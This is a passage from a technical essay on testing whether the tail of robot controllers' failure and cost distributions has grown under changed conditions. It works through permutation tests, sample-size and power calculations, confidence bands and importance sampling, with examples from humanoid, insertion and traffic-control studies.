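| Largest sideways offset (mm) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Completed insertions | 100% | 97.78% | 58.00% |
| Safety violations | 0% | 0% | 2.19% |
| Mean cost | 3.05 | 4.14 | 10.09 |

The development and stress ranges for friction and clearance meet only at their endpoints. The KL distance between the two distributions is therefore infinite, and no reweighting of development scenarios could predict the stress results. The Wasserstein distance is finite, at 0.225 for friction alone.

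These results show a general decline. Failures made up about 2% of development episodes, which put them in the tail, but 42% of stress episodes. There may also be a tail expansion. The cost formula assigns at least 8.4 to an episode that runs out of time, so the 95th percentile under stress must be at least 8.4. We can't calculate from completion rates and mean costs whether it rose by more than the median did. The engineer would need the median and 95th percentile of episode cost for each seed, which Kimiaei and colleagues could compute from their archive of individual episodes.

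Seed 4 distorts the averages. None of its candidates passed the screening tests, so the researchers used an untuned reference controller instead. It completed only 119 of its 400 stress scenarios and caused 68 of the 70 safety violations. The seven tuned controllers completed 62% of theirs, with two violations in 2,800 episodes. Nearly all their failures were timeouts without excessive force. If the tail is measured by contact force, it might therefore change little, even though the completion rate fell sharply.

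When the test conditions changed, the tuned controllers' median failure rate across training runs rose by 36 percentage points, from 0.5% to 37%, and the worst run's rate rose by 47 points, from 3.5% to 51%. The larger rise in the worst rate looks like tail expansion across runs, but the worst of seven runs gives an upper bound only on the 65th percentile.

Kimiaei and colleagues caution that the variation between seeds reflects differences in both the search and the test scenarios, because each seed had its own 400 scenarios per distribution. Their untuned reference controller was the same for every seed, so differences in the search did not affect its results. Its completion rate under stress had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the seven tuned controllers. Most of the variation among the tuned controllers therefore probably came from the search, including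 its different training scenarios.

Within each seed, all the controllers faced matched scenarios, but the development and stress scenarios were drawn separately. The data therefore can't show which successful insertions would have failed with a tighter fit.

### Wider randomization for a walking humanoid

In domain randomization, engineers train a controller in a simulator whose physical parameters vary at random, hoping that the range covers the real robot. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares domain randomization with two alternatives on a 100-kilogram humanoid. One adds random forces during training. The other, the paper's own method, uses a neural network with random weights to disturb the joints, so the disturbance depends on what the robot is doing.

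Each method was tested in 2,048 simulated episodes of 20 seconds with the standard randomization, then tested again with randomization ranges 10% wider and with varying ground friction.

| Training method | Failures, standard ranges | Failures, wider ranges | Increase in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 120 (5.9%) | 216 (10.5%) | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Random forces | 362 (17.7%) | 452 (22.1%) | 4.4 | 1.2 |
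| Network-generated disturbances | 6 (0.3%) | 33 (1.6%) | 1.3 | 5.5 |

The new method's failure rate rose by the fewest percentage points but by the largest ratio. Domain randomization's rate rose from 5.9% to 10.5%, which takes a KL distance of at least 0.016. The same distance could raise a rate of 0.3% to 1.7%, close to the 1.6% observed for the new method. By this measure, the two methods were about equally sensitive to the change, so the new method's fivefold increase isn't evidence of an unusually fragile tail.

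If the cost only records whether an episode failed, all three methods show tail expansion. The median episode succeeded in both tests, but a high percentile changed from success to failure, the 99th for the new method, the 90th for domain randomization and the 80th for random forces.

The failure counts don't show whether the failures became more severe. The paper also gives the mean and standard deviation of the robot's sideways drift. The standard deviation stayed near 2 metres for every method, but a few episodes could have become much worse without changing it much. Percentiles of absolute drift and the time of each fall would be more informative. An engineer would also need the failure count for each training seed to check whether one bad controller caused most of the increase.

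It is unclear how wide the new ranges are compared with those used in training. Cha and colleagues say the friction in the second test, 0.7 to 1.3 times its nominal value, was far outside the training range, but they list a domain randomization range of 0.6 to 1.4 times the default.

Another of their tests, on soft, uneven ground with altered feet, was certainly outside the training conditions. It used three training seeds per method. All three controllers trained with domain randomization collapsed within 6 seconds. Two of the three trained with random forces collapsed within a minute, and none of those trained with the new method did. The domain randomization failures would have been hard to predict from that method's 89.5% success rate with wider ranges.

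### Three levels of visual change

*LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve policies that control a simulated humanoid from camera images as it does household tasks. Half of the 100 tasks need a single skill, and the others combine several. The "Low" level changes textures and lighting, "Mid" also changes the camera and the shading of materials, and "High" adds distracting objects, lens distortion and different robot colours. Each policy had 20 trials per task at each level. The table gives success rates for the two best policies and the average of all twelve.

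| Policy and tasks | No change | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-1, single skill | 85.2% | 90.0% | 85.4% | 70.5% |
| XR-1, several skills | 75.1% | 71.1% | 57.7% | 39.5% |
| DM0.5, single skill | 90.1% | 89.3% | 86.9% | 83.0% |
| DM0.5, several skills | 65.7% | 60.8% | 58.5% | 42.5% |
| Average of twelve, single skill | 63.4% | 57.1% | 53.8% | 47.8% |
| Average of twelve, several skills | 32.8% | 26.3% | 23.0% | 16.3% |

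On tasks that combine several skills, XR-1's failure rate rose from 25% to 60%. This is mostly a general decline rather than one limited to the tail, since the median episode also changed from success to failure.

The averages could still hide a tail across tasks. XR-1's success rate on single-skill tasks fell by 14.7 percentage points between no change and High. XR-1 might have done slightly worse on every task, or it might have gone from always succeeding to always failing on about seven of the 50. Success rates for each task would help distinguish these cases, although with 20 trials the standard error for one task can be as high as 11 points. Results for each episode would help more, because the Low and Mid trials reuse the starting positions of the unchanged trials, so an engineer could count how many successes became failures on each task.

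As in the hazard-count experiment, each configuration was trained only once, so the results can't show whether the tail grew across runs or whether DM0.5 would still lead XR-1 at the High level after retraining.

Because the three levels combine several changes, they don't show which change lowered performance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports results for individual changes, using SmolVLA policies on simulated manipulation tasks. The success rate was 79% without changes, 64% with a different object layout, 60% with different lighting, 39% with a different starting position for the robot, 34% with a different camera view and 6% with altered language instructions. These averages also show a general decline. Choosing a distance looks harder too, because a Wasserstein distance based only on physical conditions would be zero for the altered instructions,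 which lowered success the most.

### Guarantees for new conditions

Researchers have recently sought guarantees that hold when conditions change, but mostly for averages. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) gives a high-probability upper bound on expected cost when the conditions in use lie within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training conditions. The bound accounts for the finite training sample and the shift, but it requires a regularity condition, and the user has to choose the distance.

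Data from the real system can replace part of that choice. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between a model's predictions and the system's average behaviour across all states, with a stated probability. Sampling the states more densely tightens the bound. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones into a confidence interval for mean real performance. If trials are scored only as success or failure, the interval covers the real failure rate but doesn't measure how severe the failures are.

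In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test a specific controller for a specific workplace before it acts there. They assume that an older, safe controller is already at work and use only its recorded episodes. Their test uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions that the new controller would have been more likely to take than the old one. The test remains valid however often the engineer checks the results, so testing can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the old controller almost never does what the new one would do, a few episodes carry most of the weight and the test needs far more data.

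## How can one test whether a tail has grown?

Suppose an engineer changes a training method, or moves a robot to a new floor, and then sees a worse result than any before. The tail may have grown, or the new sample may just be unlucky. To tell which, the engineer has to compare the apparent growth with what chance alone would produce. It is best to choose the method of comparison before looking at the results, because two small samples nearly always differ in some way that resembles tail growth.

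### Setting up the test

The engineer starts by naming one quantity. For a cost that varies smoothly, a good choice is the change in the 90th percentile minus the change in the median:

D = [Q′(0.9) − Q(0.9)] − [Q′(0.5) − Q(0.5)]

A positive D counts as tail expansion only if the 90th percentile itself got worse. When failures form a separate group, the share of costs above a fixed threshold is a better measure. If falls rise from 2.2% to 4.2% of crossings, neither the 90th nor the 95th percentile is likely to move much, because both are still costs of crossings without a fall.

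The engineer then uses episodes as the unit of analysis if the claim is about one finished controller, or training runs if it is about a training method.

Matched scenarios remove some of the noise. Suppose one controller makes 1,000 crossings on each floor, with the same starting positions and the same pushes. It falls on both floors in 12 scenarios, only on the new floor in 30, and only on the old floor in 10. If the floor makes no difference, each of the 40 falls that happened on only one floor was equally likely to happen on either, and the probability that 30 or more would happen on the new one, called the p-value, is 0.1%. The fall rate rose by 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 3.2. The same totals from unmatched scenarios would give a 95% interval of 0.5 to 3.5.

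The engineer can also test several controllers on both floors and calculate D for each one. Suppose the five values of D are 0.8, 2.4, 3.0, 5.1 and 7.2 seconds. If the floor makes no difference, each D is as likely to be negative as positive, so the chance that all five are positive is 1 in 32 (p = 0.031). With 94% confidence, the median D of all controllers the training method could produce is between 0.8 and 7.2 seconds, whatever the distribution of D. Five runs can therefore give fairly good evidence when the same controllers are tested under both conditions.

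An engineer can't pair runs this way when testing a new training method, because each run uses only one method. Giving both methods the same seed numbers doesn't help much, as Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs showed. The engineer has to compare two independent sets of runs, which is much harder.

### How often chance makes the worst case look worse

If the new method has not changed the distribution of outcomes and both methods have the same number of runs, the worst run will come from the new method half the time. It can also be much worse than the old method's worst run by chance. For example, if 20% of runs fail under both methods, there is a 22% chance that five runs of the new method include at least one failure while five runs of the old one include none. To an engineer, the new method would then seem to have introduced failures.

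Large samples have the same problem if the tail follows a power law. Suppose P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a), where a is the tail index. Let M be the largest of n costs under the old condition and M′ the largest of n under the new one. We need to know how often M′ exceeds rM if nothing has changed.

For a single cost X, the quantity (X/m)^(−a) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the largest cost gives the smallest of these uniform values. The probability that the smallest of n uniform values exceeds t/n is (1 − t/n)^n, which approaches e^(−t) for large n. So n times the smallest value is approximately an exponential variable with mean 1. Call it E for the old sample and E′ for the new one. Then

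M = m(n/E)^(1/a) and M′ = m(n/E′)^(1/a)

and M′ > rM exactly when E > r^a E′. Given E′ = t, this has probability e^(−r^a t). Averaging over t gives

P(M′ > rM) = ∫ e^(−t) e^(−r^a t) dt = 1/(1 + r^a)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. For a = 2 and r = 2, the probability is 1/5.

| Tail index | New worst cost over 1.5 times the old | Over 2 times | Over 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 33% | 25% |
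| 2 | 31% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 16% | 6% | 1% |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of episodes n, so collecting more data doesn't make the comparison of worst cases any more reliable. For the wandering robot, whose tail index was 2, the slowest crossing in one set of 500 episodes would be more than twice as long as the slowest in a second set 20% of the time. The reverse is equally likely, so the two would differ by more than a factor of two 40% of the time. Even with only five costs in each sample, the 20% figure falls only to 18%.

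The sample sizes have to be equal. If the new condition has twice as many episodes as the old one, the chance that its worst cost is more than double the old one's rises from 20% to 33%.

Estimates of a less extreme percentile are far more stable. With 500 crossings per condition, the estimated 95th percentile of the wandering robot's crossing time has a standard error of about 2 seconds on a true value of 20 seconds, so it is practically impossible for the estimate to double by chance.

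### Five runs against five

A permutation test calculates a p-value without assuming a shape for the distribution. If the two conditions are the same, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, and all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs into two sets of five are equally likely. The p-value is the fraction of these divisions that look at least as bad for the new condition as the actual division does.

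Suppose the new condition includes the four worst runs. Its fifth run could be any of the other six, so 6 of the 252 divisions meet this description, and p = 6/252 = 0.024. If it includes the three worst but not the fourth, the test counts every division with the three worst runs in the new condition. The other two runs could be any pair from the remaining seven, so there are 21 such divisions and p = 21/252 = 0.083.

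| New condition holds | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | 30 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst run | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The two worst | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.237 | 0.246 |
| The three worst | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| The four worst | – | 0.024 | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| The five worst | – | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.026 |

These values are one-sided, which is suitable if the engineer decided in advance to look only for a worse tail. An engineer who would also have reported an improvement should double them.

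A low p-value from this test shows that the conditions differ, but the difference may only be that every run is slower by the same amount. To test for tail expansion, the engineer first has to align the medians by subtracting each condition's median from its costs.

Alignment makes the test inexact. The permutation argument requires that any run could equally well have carried either label. Subtracting each set's own estimated median violates this requirement, because an error in either median shifts all of that set's costs together. With exponentially distributed costs and five runs per condition, the two highest aligned costs both come from the new condition 17% of the time, while the permutation calculation gives 22%.

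The error can be more serious when about half of all runs fail. Suppose three of five old runs fail and two of five new ones do. The old median is then the cost of a failed run, so the old failures end up near zero after alignment. The new median is the cost of a successful run, so the two new failures end up far above all the other values. The tail appears to have grown in the aligned data, although the new condition had fewer failures.

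With five runs per condition, subtracting the median from five different costs leaves exactly two above zero, so the new condition can account for at most the two worst aligned costs. The lowest possible p-value for growth in an upper percentile is therefore 0.222, so this method cannot show tail expansion at the 5% level, whatever the outcome. The lowest possible p-value is 0.091 with six runs per condition, 0.096 with seven and 0.038 with eight.

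If earlier experiments with many runs have established both medians, the engineer can subtract those values instead. The test is then exact again, and finding the four worst of the ten runs in the condition being tested still gives p = 0.024. Without established medians, five runs per condition can show at most that something got worse.

### A traffic controller with four seeds

*MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) trained controllers for the traffic lights at 16 simulated intersections in Hangzhou and published the result of every seed. A language model designed the traffic scenarios used in training. The baseline, A2, restricted these scenarios fairly tightly, and A8 allowed more varied ones. A7 used the same kind of scenarios as A2, but the language model also helped define the reward. The table gives returns (higher is better) and the delay per vehicle (lower is better).

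| Variant | Seed 200 | Seed 300 | Seed 400 | Seed 500 | Range | Standard deviation | Delay in seconds, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 158.97 | 156.75 | 159.63 | 152.82 | 6.81 | 3.07 | 711 ± 143 |
| A7 | 159.63 | 157.93 | 160.15 | 157.76 | 2.39 | 1.20 | 571 ± 141 |
| A8 | 161.18 | 158.95 | 166.08 | 154.72 | 11.36 | 4.73 | 602 ± 203 |

The range across seeds grew from 6.81 in A2 to 11.36 in A8, but the tail did not expand. The worst seed improved by 1.90 points, from 152.82 to 154.72, and the range grew because the best seed improved by 6.45 points.

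The increase in spread could also be noise. The ratio of the two variances is (4.73/3.07)², or about 2.4. With four normally distributed results in each set and equal true variances, this ratio would exceed 9.3 5% of the time, so 2.4 is not unusual. But the test would miss even a tripling of the true standard deviation about half the time.

A8's variance is 15.5 times A7's. This is the largest of three possible ratios and was picked after seeing the data, so the 5% threshold is about 28, not 9.3. The result suggests, at most, that A7 and A8 differ in stability.

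Wu goes further and writes that A7 "guarantees improvement regardless of random seed", because its worst seed (157.76) beat the baseline's mean (157.04). Four successes out of four can't support this, since with 95% confidence, up to 53% of new A7 seeds could fall below 157.04. The baseline's mean is also uncertain, and its 95% interval of 152.2 to 161.9 contains all four A7 results. Two of the four baseline seeds scored higher than A7's two weakest seeds, so someone who retrained both controllers could easily get a worse one from A7.

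A permutation test gives a similar result. The baseline has the two worst of the eight A2 and A7 runs, which would happen by chance 21% of the time. A7 beat the baseline at every seed number, but even if runs with the same seed can be fairly paired, that would happen by chance one time in 16. Wu acknowledges that four seeds give too little power for formal significance. The paper's rank tests also found no significant differences, although the reported test statistics of 1, 2 and 0.5 don't match the values of 4.5, 5 and 6 calculated from the published returns.

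These returns are also hard to compare because the variants didn't face matched scenarios. The returns come from the last 20 episodes of training, when the traffic depended on each variant's curriculum and on how well each controller had been doing, so some of the spread may come from easier or harder traffic. The delays also don't show the same gain in stability. A7 had a lower mean delay than the baseline, but its standard deviation across seeds was almost the same, at 141 seconds compared with 143.

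### Identical algorithms that looked different

Researchers have known for years that small sets of runs can produce false differences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten controllers for the HalfCheetah robot with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, varying only the seed. They split the runs into two sets of five and plotted the average learning curve of each set. The curves were so far apart that they seemed to come from different algorithms.

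The picture is a useful warning, but the test beside it is hard to interpret. Henderson and colleagues report an "average 2-sample t-test across entire training distribution", with t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. A single t-test comparing five final scores with five others would give p of about 0.00002 for that t, so the two numbers can't come from one such test. They may be averages over tests at many points along the curves. An average of p-values isn't a p-value, and neighbouring points on a learning curve aren't independent evidence, because a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next. A two-sided permutation test on the ten runs could not give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008, even if the two sets of scores didn't overlap.

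Henderson and colleagues also compared algorithms with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. When they compared DDPG, another control algorithm, with PPO on HalfCheetah, the gap was 0.8 and the reported p-value was 0.036, which comes from an approximation for large samples. They had only five runs of each algorithm. Of the 252 ways to divide ten results into two groups of five, 20 give a gap of at least 0.8, so the exact p-value is 0.079. When the two groups don't overlap at all, the approximate p-value is 0.004 and the exact one is 0.008. The test also isn't designed for tails, since it counts a gap anywhere in the distribution.

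Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, produced a similar false alarm with a clearer test. They ran the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah in two sets of five seeds, so the true difference between the means was zero. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances, still gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 259 to 1,564 points.

To measure how often false alarms occur, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly divided them into two random groups and tested for a difference. For small groups, the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while Welch's test gave them only slightly more than 5% of the time. They therefore prefer Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. An engineer can check a tail test by applying it to random halves of a large set of runs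 from one unchanged method and counting the false alarms.

### How many runs a test needs

A test can also miss real growth. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore differently. With five seeds each, the mean returns differed by 1,382 points, but Welch's test gave p = 0.1. If the true difference were that large and the standard deviations were as measured, the test would miss it 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% with ten. With ten new seeds each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). Colas and colleagues warn that standard deviations estimated from five seeds are often too low, which makes the number of seeds calculated from them too small.

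Those figures are for means, and testing a tail takes more runs. Suppose the old method never fails and the new one fails in 30% of runs, about PPO's failure rate on the pendulum task. With no failures among the old runs, the permutation table shows how many of the new runs must fail to reach the 5% level.

| Runs per condition | Failures needed | Chance of detecting the growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3% |
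| 10 | 4 | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 76% |
| 30 | 5 | 97% |

With five runs per condition, the test would almost never detect a rise in the failure rate from 0% to 30%, even though a controller that fails 30% of the time would be unacceptable for most purposes. A rise from 10% to 30% is harder to detect because the old runs would include failures too. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly 50 runs per condition.

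Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, investigated how much computation reliable comparisons require, even for average performance. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small benchmark tasks and treated those results as the truth. Then they drew 1,000 smaller datasets at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per algorithm-task pair, and calculated bootstrap intervals.

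When all tasks had equal weight, the intervals were unreliable with fewer than about 100 seeds. Another weighting was designed so that no algorithm could come first merely because of the choice of weights. It gave valid intervals with fewer seeds, but they were too wide to separate the algorithms. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless it was far ahead of the others.

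Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers should make weaker claims about rankings and do more experiments on how algorithms work. The same advice applies to tails, as Bjorck and colleagues' diagnosis of stuck actions showed. But Jordan and colleagues aimed to rank several algorithms over a whole benchmark, so their seed counts don't carry over directly to a single task.

### Adding runs until the result is clear

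An ordinary test is no longer valid if an engineer sees p = 0.083 after five runs each, adds five more and tests again. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) calls this p-hacking, because each extra test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. With normally distributed data and a 5% threshold, testing twice at evenly spaced points raises the rate of false alarms to about 8%, and testing five times raises it to 14%.

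Sequential tests use stricter thresholds so that the engineer can check the results repeatedly. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) is a sequential test for training runs. Each algorithm gets five runs, and a permutation test checks for a difference. If the evidence isn't strong enough, each gets five more, up to a limit set in advance. The thresholds limit the chance of even one false alarm across all checks and all pairs of algorithms.

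In an example on HalfCheetah, five runs of each algorithm were enough to conclude that SAC was better than PPO. On Hopper, ten runs of each were enough to separate SAC from DDPG and TRPO, but 30 were not enough to separate it from PPO. Mathieu and colleagues describe SAC and PPO as performing equally on Hopper, though failing to find a difference isn't evidence that none exists.

The method compares means, and its guarantee for small samples covers only the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical. A rejection could therefore reflect a change in the median, the spread or the tail, so an engineer who wants to know about the tail still has to examine it separately.

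For episodes, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test that works like a series of bets. It compares the average of any score between 0 and 1, and it can be adapted to tails by giving an episode a score of 1 if its cost exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. The engineer starts with a stake of 1 and, after each pair of episodes, multiplies it by

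1 + ξ × (new score − old score)

where ξ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction to bet, chosen before seeing the pair. If the new condition exceeds the threshold no more often than the old one, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore check after every pair and stop as soon as it does.

With ξ = 0.5, a fall only on the new floor multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a fall only on the old floor halves it. Eight falls on the new floor with none on the old one would raise the stake to 25.6, enough to stop. In the example with 1,000 matched scenarios, the 30 falls only on the new floor and the 10 only on the old one would bring the stake to about 187, so the engineer could have stopped before the end.

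Snyder and colleagues report that their test needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed sample size. The test separated controllers faster when it used detailed progress scores instead of success or failure. A tail threshold reduces each episode to a yes or no, so the reduction in trials is likely to be smaller.

### Checking many percentiles

An engineer who doesn't know where the tail has changed may compare the 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles and report whichever grew most. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm among the four is between 5% and 20%. It is below 20% if false alarms tend to occur together, as they usually do for neighbouring percentiles.

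With five runs, agreement between the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles isn't independent confirmation, because all three depend on the same two worst runs.

The simplest way to avoid the problem of multiple comparisons is to choose one percentile in advance. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend for multiple experiments, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. When five runs are compared with five others, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, so with more than 12 comparisons no result could meet the corrected threshold.

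A permutation test can account for the overlap between percentiles more efficiently. For each relabelling of the runs, the engineer divides the growth at each chosen percentile by its typical chance variation and takes the largest result. The p-value is the share of relabellings in which this largest result is at least as great as in the actual data. Choosing the most striking percentile gives the actual data no unfair advantage, because the engineer makes the same choice in every relabelling.

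Comparing many tasks or controllers creates the same problem. An engineer who tests for tail growth on 59 tasks, as many as Tanaka and Mahmood used, should expect about three false alarms at the 5% level if nothing has changed. Ten controllers make 45 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them leaves each comparison with little power. *AnyRank* (2026) presents a sequential method that ranks several robot controllers with fewer trials than the Bonferroni correction needs.

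### Three possible verdicts

The evidence supports growth if the quantity chosen in advance got worse, the change is statistically significant after any correction for repeated looks or multiple comparisons, and the interval for the change excludes zero. This conclusion applies only to the unit tested. In Cha and colleagues' humanoid tests, for example, failures rose from 6 to 33. If the episodes were independent, chance would produce an increase this large less than once in 100,000 times. The failure rate of the tested controllers almost certainly rose, but newly trained controllers might not show the same increase.

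A result is compatible with noise if the test could have detected growth but didn't. The report should then state how much growth the data still allow, because a wide interval around zero is weak evidence of stability. The wider spread of A8 in *MAESTRO* is one example, because the test could easily have missed even a threefold increase in the true standard deviation.

An engineer cannot assess growth if no possible result could have passed the test, or if the published numbers don't include the quantity in question. This applies to a comparison of five runs with five others using estimated medians, and to papers that publish only means and standard errors. It also applies to the experiments by Tetteh and Fleming with one training run for each number of hazards, when the claim is about the training method. The engineer then needs more runs, known medians or the individual results. A p-value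 calculated from the existing data would be misleading whether it was high or low.

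## How can more be learned about the tail without many more training runs?

When more training runs are too expensive, an engineer can still learn much more about the existing controllers. None of the methods below shows what the next training run would produce, because only new runs can reveal the variation between runs. An engineer can test a robot on icy floors, where it is likely to fall, but has no similar way to pick seeds that are likely to fail, because a seed number doesn't indicate how training will go.

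### Bounds on the whole distribution

The order-statistic bound covers one quantile, which the engineer has to choose before seeing the data. A confidence band covers all quantiles at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides one for independent episodes, whatever the distribution of costs. With 95% confidence, at every cost x,

true share of episodes above x ≤ observed share above x + ε, where ε = √(ln 20 / 2n)

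| Episodes | ε, DKW | ε, exact calculation | Largest share above the worst observed cost, order-statistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.7% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| 40 | 19.4% | 18.9% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 12.2% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.3% |

Suppose 4 of 100 crossings take more than 30 seconds. The band's upper limit on the true share of such crossings is 16.2%. If the engineer had chosen that threshold in advance, an ordinary bound for a single proportion would have given 8.9%. The band's limit is higher, but it still holds if the engineer picks the threshold after looking at the results.

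The band is just as wide in the far tail as in the middle, so it bounds extreme crossing times poorly. With 1,000 episodes, it allows up to 3.9% of crossings to be slower than the slowest one observed, while the order-statistic bound allows at most 0.3%. The order-statistic bound is the better choice for an engineer who cares only about the 99th percentile.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* applies such bands to robot arms trained by imitation. It replaces the DKW formula with an exact calculation from 1951, which differs noticeably only in small samples. The researchers changed the colours in five simulated tasks and computed 100 bands per task, each from 40 episodes. They compared the bands with a distribution estimated from 1,000 episodes. The bands held 91% to 97% of the time, about as expected from 100 trials of a 95% method. Estimates without a band were too optimistic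 about half the time.

The effects of the colour changes were hard to predict. A lime-green can and a beige floor greatly reduced one controller's performance, while a blue cube made little difference to another's. The researchers therefore recommend testing directly in the new conditions. On a real robot trained to pour ice from a red cup, they ran 50 trials with another red object in view and 50 with objects of other colours. The robot succeeded 4 times in the first setting and 38 times in the second, which gave lower bounds of 3.5% and 64.1% on its success rates. A user who needs a success rate of at least 60% could accept the robot only in the second setting.

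These success-rate bounds add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the confidence exactly 95%. Two engineers with the same 38 successes would therefore report slightly different bounds. Both kinds of bound require independent trials under constant conditions. Testing as daylight fades would break that requirement, and so would continuing to test until the results look good.

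### Importance sampling

Most ordinary test episodes of a reliable controller are successes and say little about how it fails. Importance sampling, which Tangri and Calliess used to reweight recorded episodes, can also guide the choice of tests. The engineer tests difficult conditions more often than they occur in use, then corrects for the difference. If a condition has probability P in use and Q in testing, each episode under that condition gets a weight of w = P/Q. The estimated failure rate is

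(1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. On average this equals the true rate, provided that the tests can include every condition in which the controller can fail.

Suppose 1% of the walking robot's crossings are on ice. It falls in 20% of those and, unknown to the engineer, in 0.1% of crossings on dry ground, so the true rate of falls is about 0.3%. The engineer tests 1,000 crossings, half of them on ice. Each icy crossing has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each dry one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

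About 100 falls on ice contribute 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2% to the estimate, and a single fall on dry ground adds another 0.2%. The 500 dry crossings have a 61% chance of including no fall, which would make the estimate about a third too low. One dry fall would make it about a third too high.

The table shows how many test crossings would match the precision of 10,000 ordinary ones.

| Share of tests on ice | Weight of a dry fall | Crossings needed if dry falls never happen | Crossings needed if 0.1% of dry crossings end in a fall |
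|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary testing) | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 12.5% | 1.13 | 780 | 4,300 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 180 | 6,700 |
| 99% | 99 | 81 | 330,000 |

(Each crossing's condition is drawn at random with the stated share.)

If the robot falls on dry ground very rarely rather than never, testing almost entirely on ice is 33 times worse than ordinary testing. An engineer who believes the robot never falls there would think this the best plan. The tests would rarely expose the mistake, because 1,000 of them would include only about ten dry crossings, and 99% of the time none of those ten would end in a fall.

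Defensive sampling, a common safeguard, draws a fixed share λ of the tests from the ordinary conditions. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this safeguard to estimate very low error rates of language models. The tests can still miss failures, especially if there are several separate kinds. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) gives an example with two failure regions, where a simple sampling distribution wastes many tests in the gap between them.

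The estimate also depends on P. If ice makes up 2% of crossings instead of 1%, the robot falls on ice twice as often in use, and no amount of testing with the wrong P would reveal the error.

### How much testing it saves

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested importance sampling on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and on a simulated racing car. After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. That was far too few falls to learn which starting conditions were dangerous, so they trained a network on data from earlier, weaker versions of the same controller to predict failures. They then used its predictions to help choose starting conditions.

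Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car (a 14-fold reduction) and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (a 34-fold reduction). Uesato and colleagues checked the estimates against 5 million ordinary episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, so the reductions didn't come from missing an important group of failures.

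The method assumes that the finished controller fails in roughly the same situations as its earlier versions. If the network underestimates the risk of some starting positions, the estimate will usually be too low, as in the ice example. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary tests, and using the result from those tests if they produce several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

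*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) found smaller savings with learned driving controllers on a simulated highway. Its method repeatedly shifts the traffic conditions towards those that brought the car closest to a collision. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, 100,000 simulations with this method gave a standard error of 8.9 per million, compared with 14.1 per million for ordinary sampling. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 500, the two methods were equally precise.

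O'Kelly and colleagues also ran 1.3 million ordinary simulations for comparison. The importance-sampling estimate was lower than the ordinary one at three of four danger thresholds, and at one of those three the gap was 2.5 standard errors (1.08 per thousand against 1.33). These differences could be chance, but we would also expect them if the altered traffic rarely produced some kinds of near-collision.

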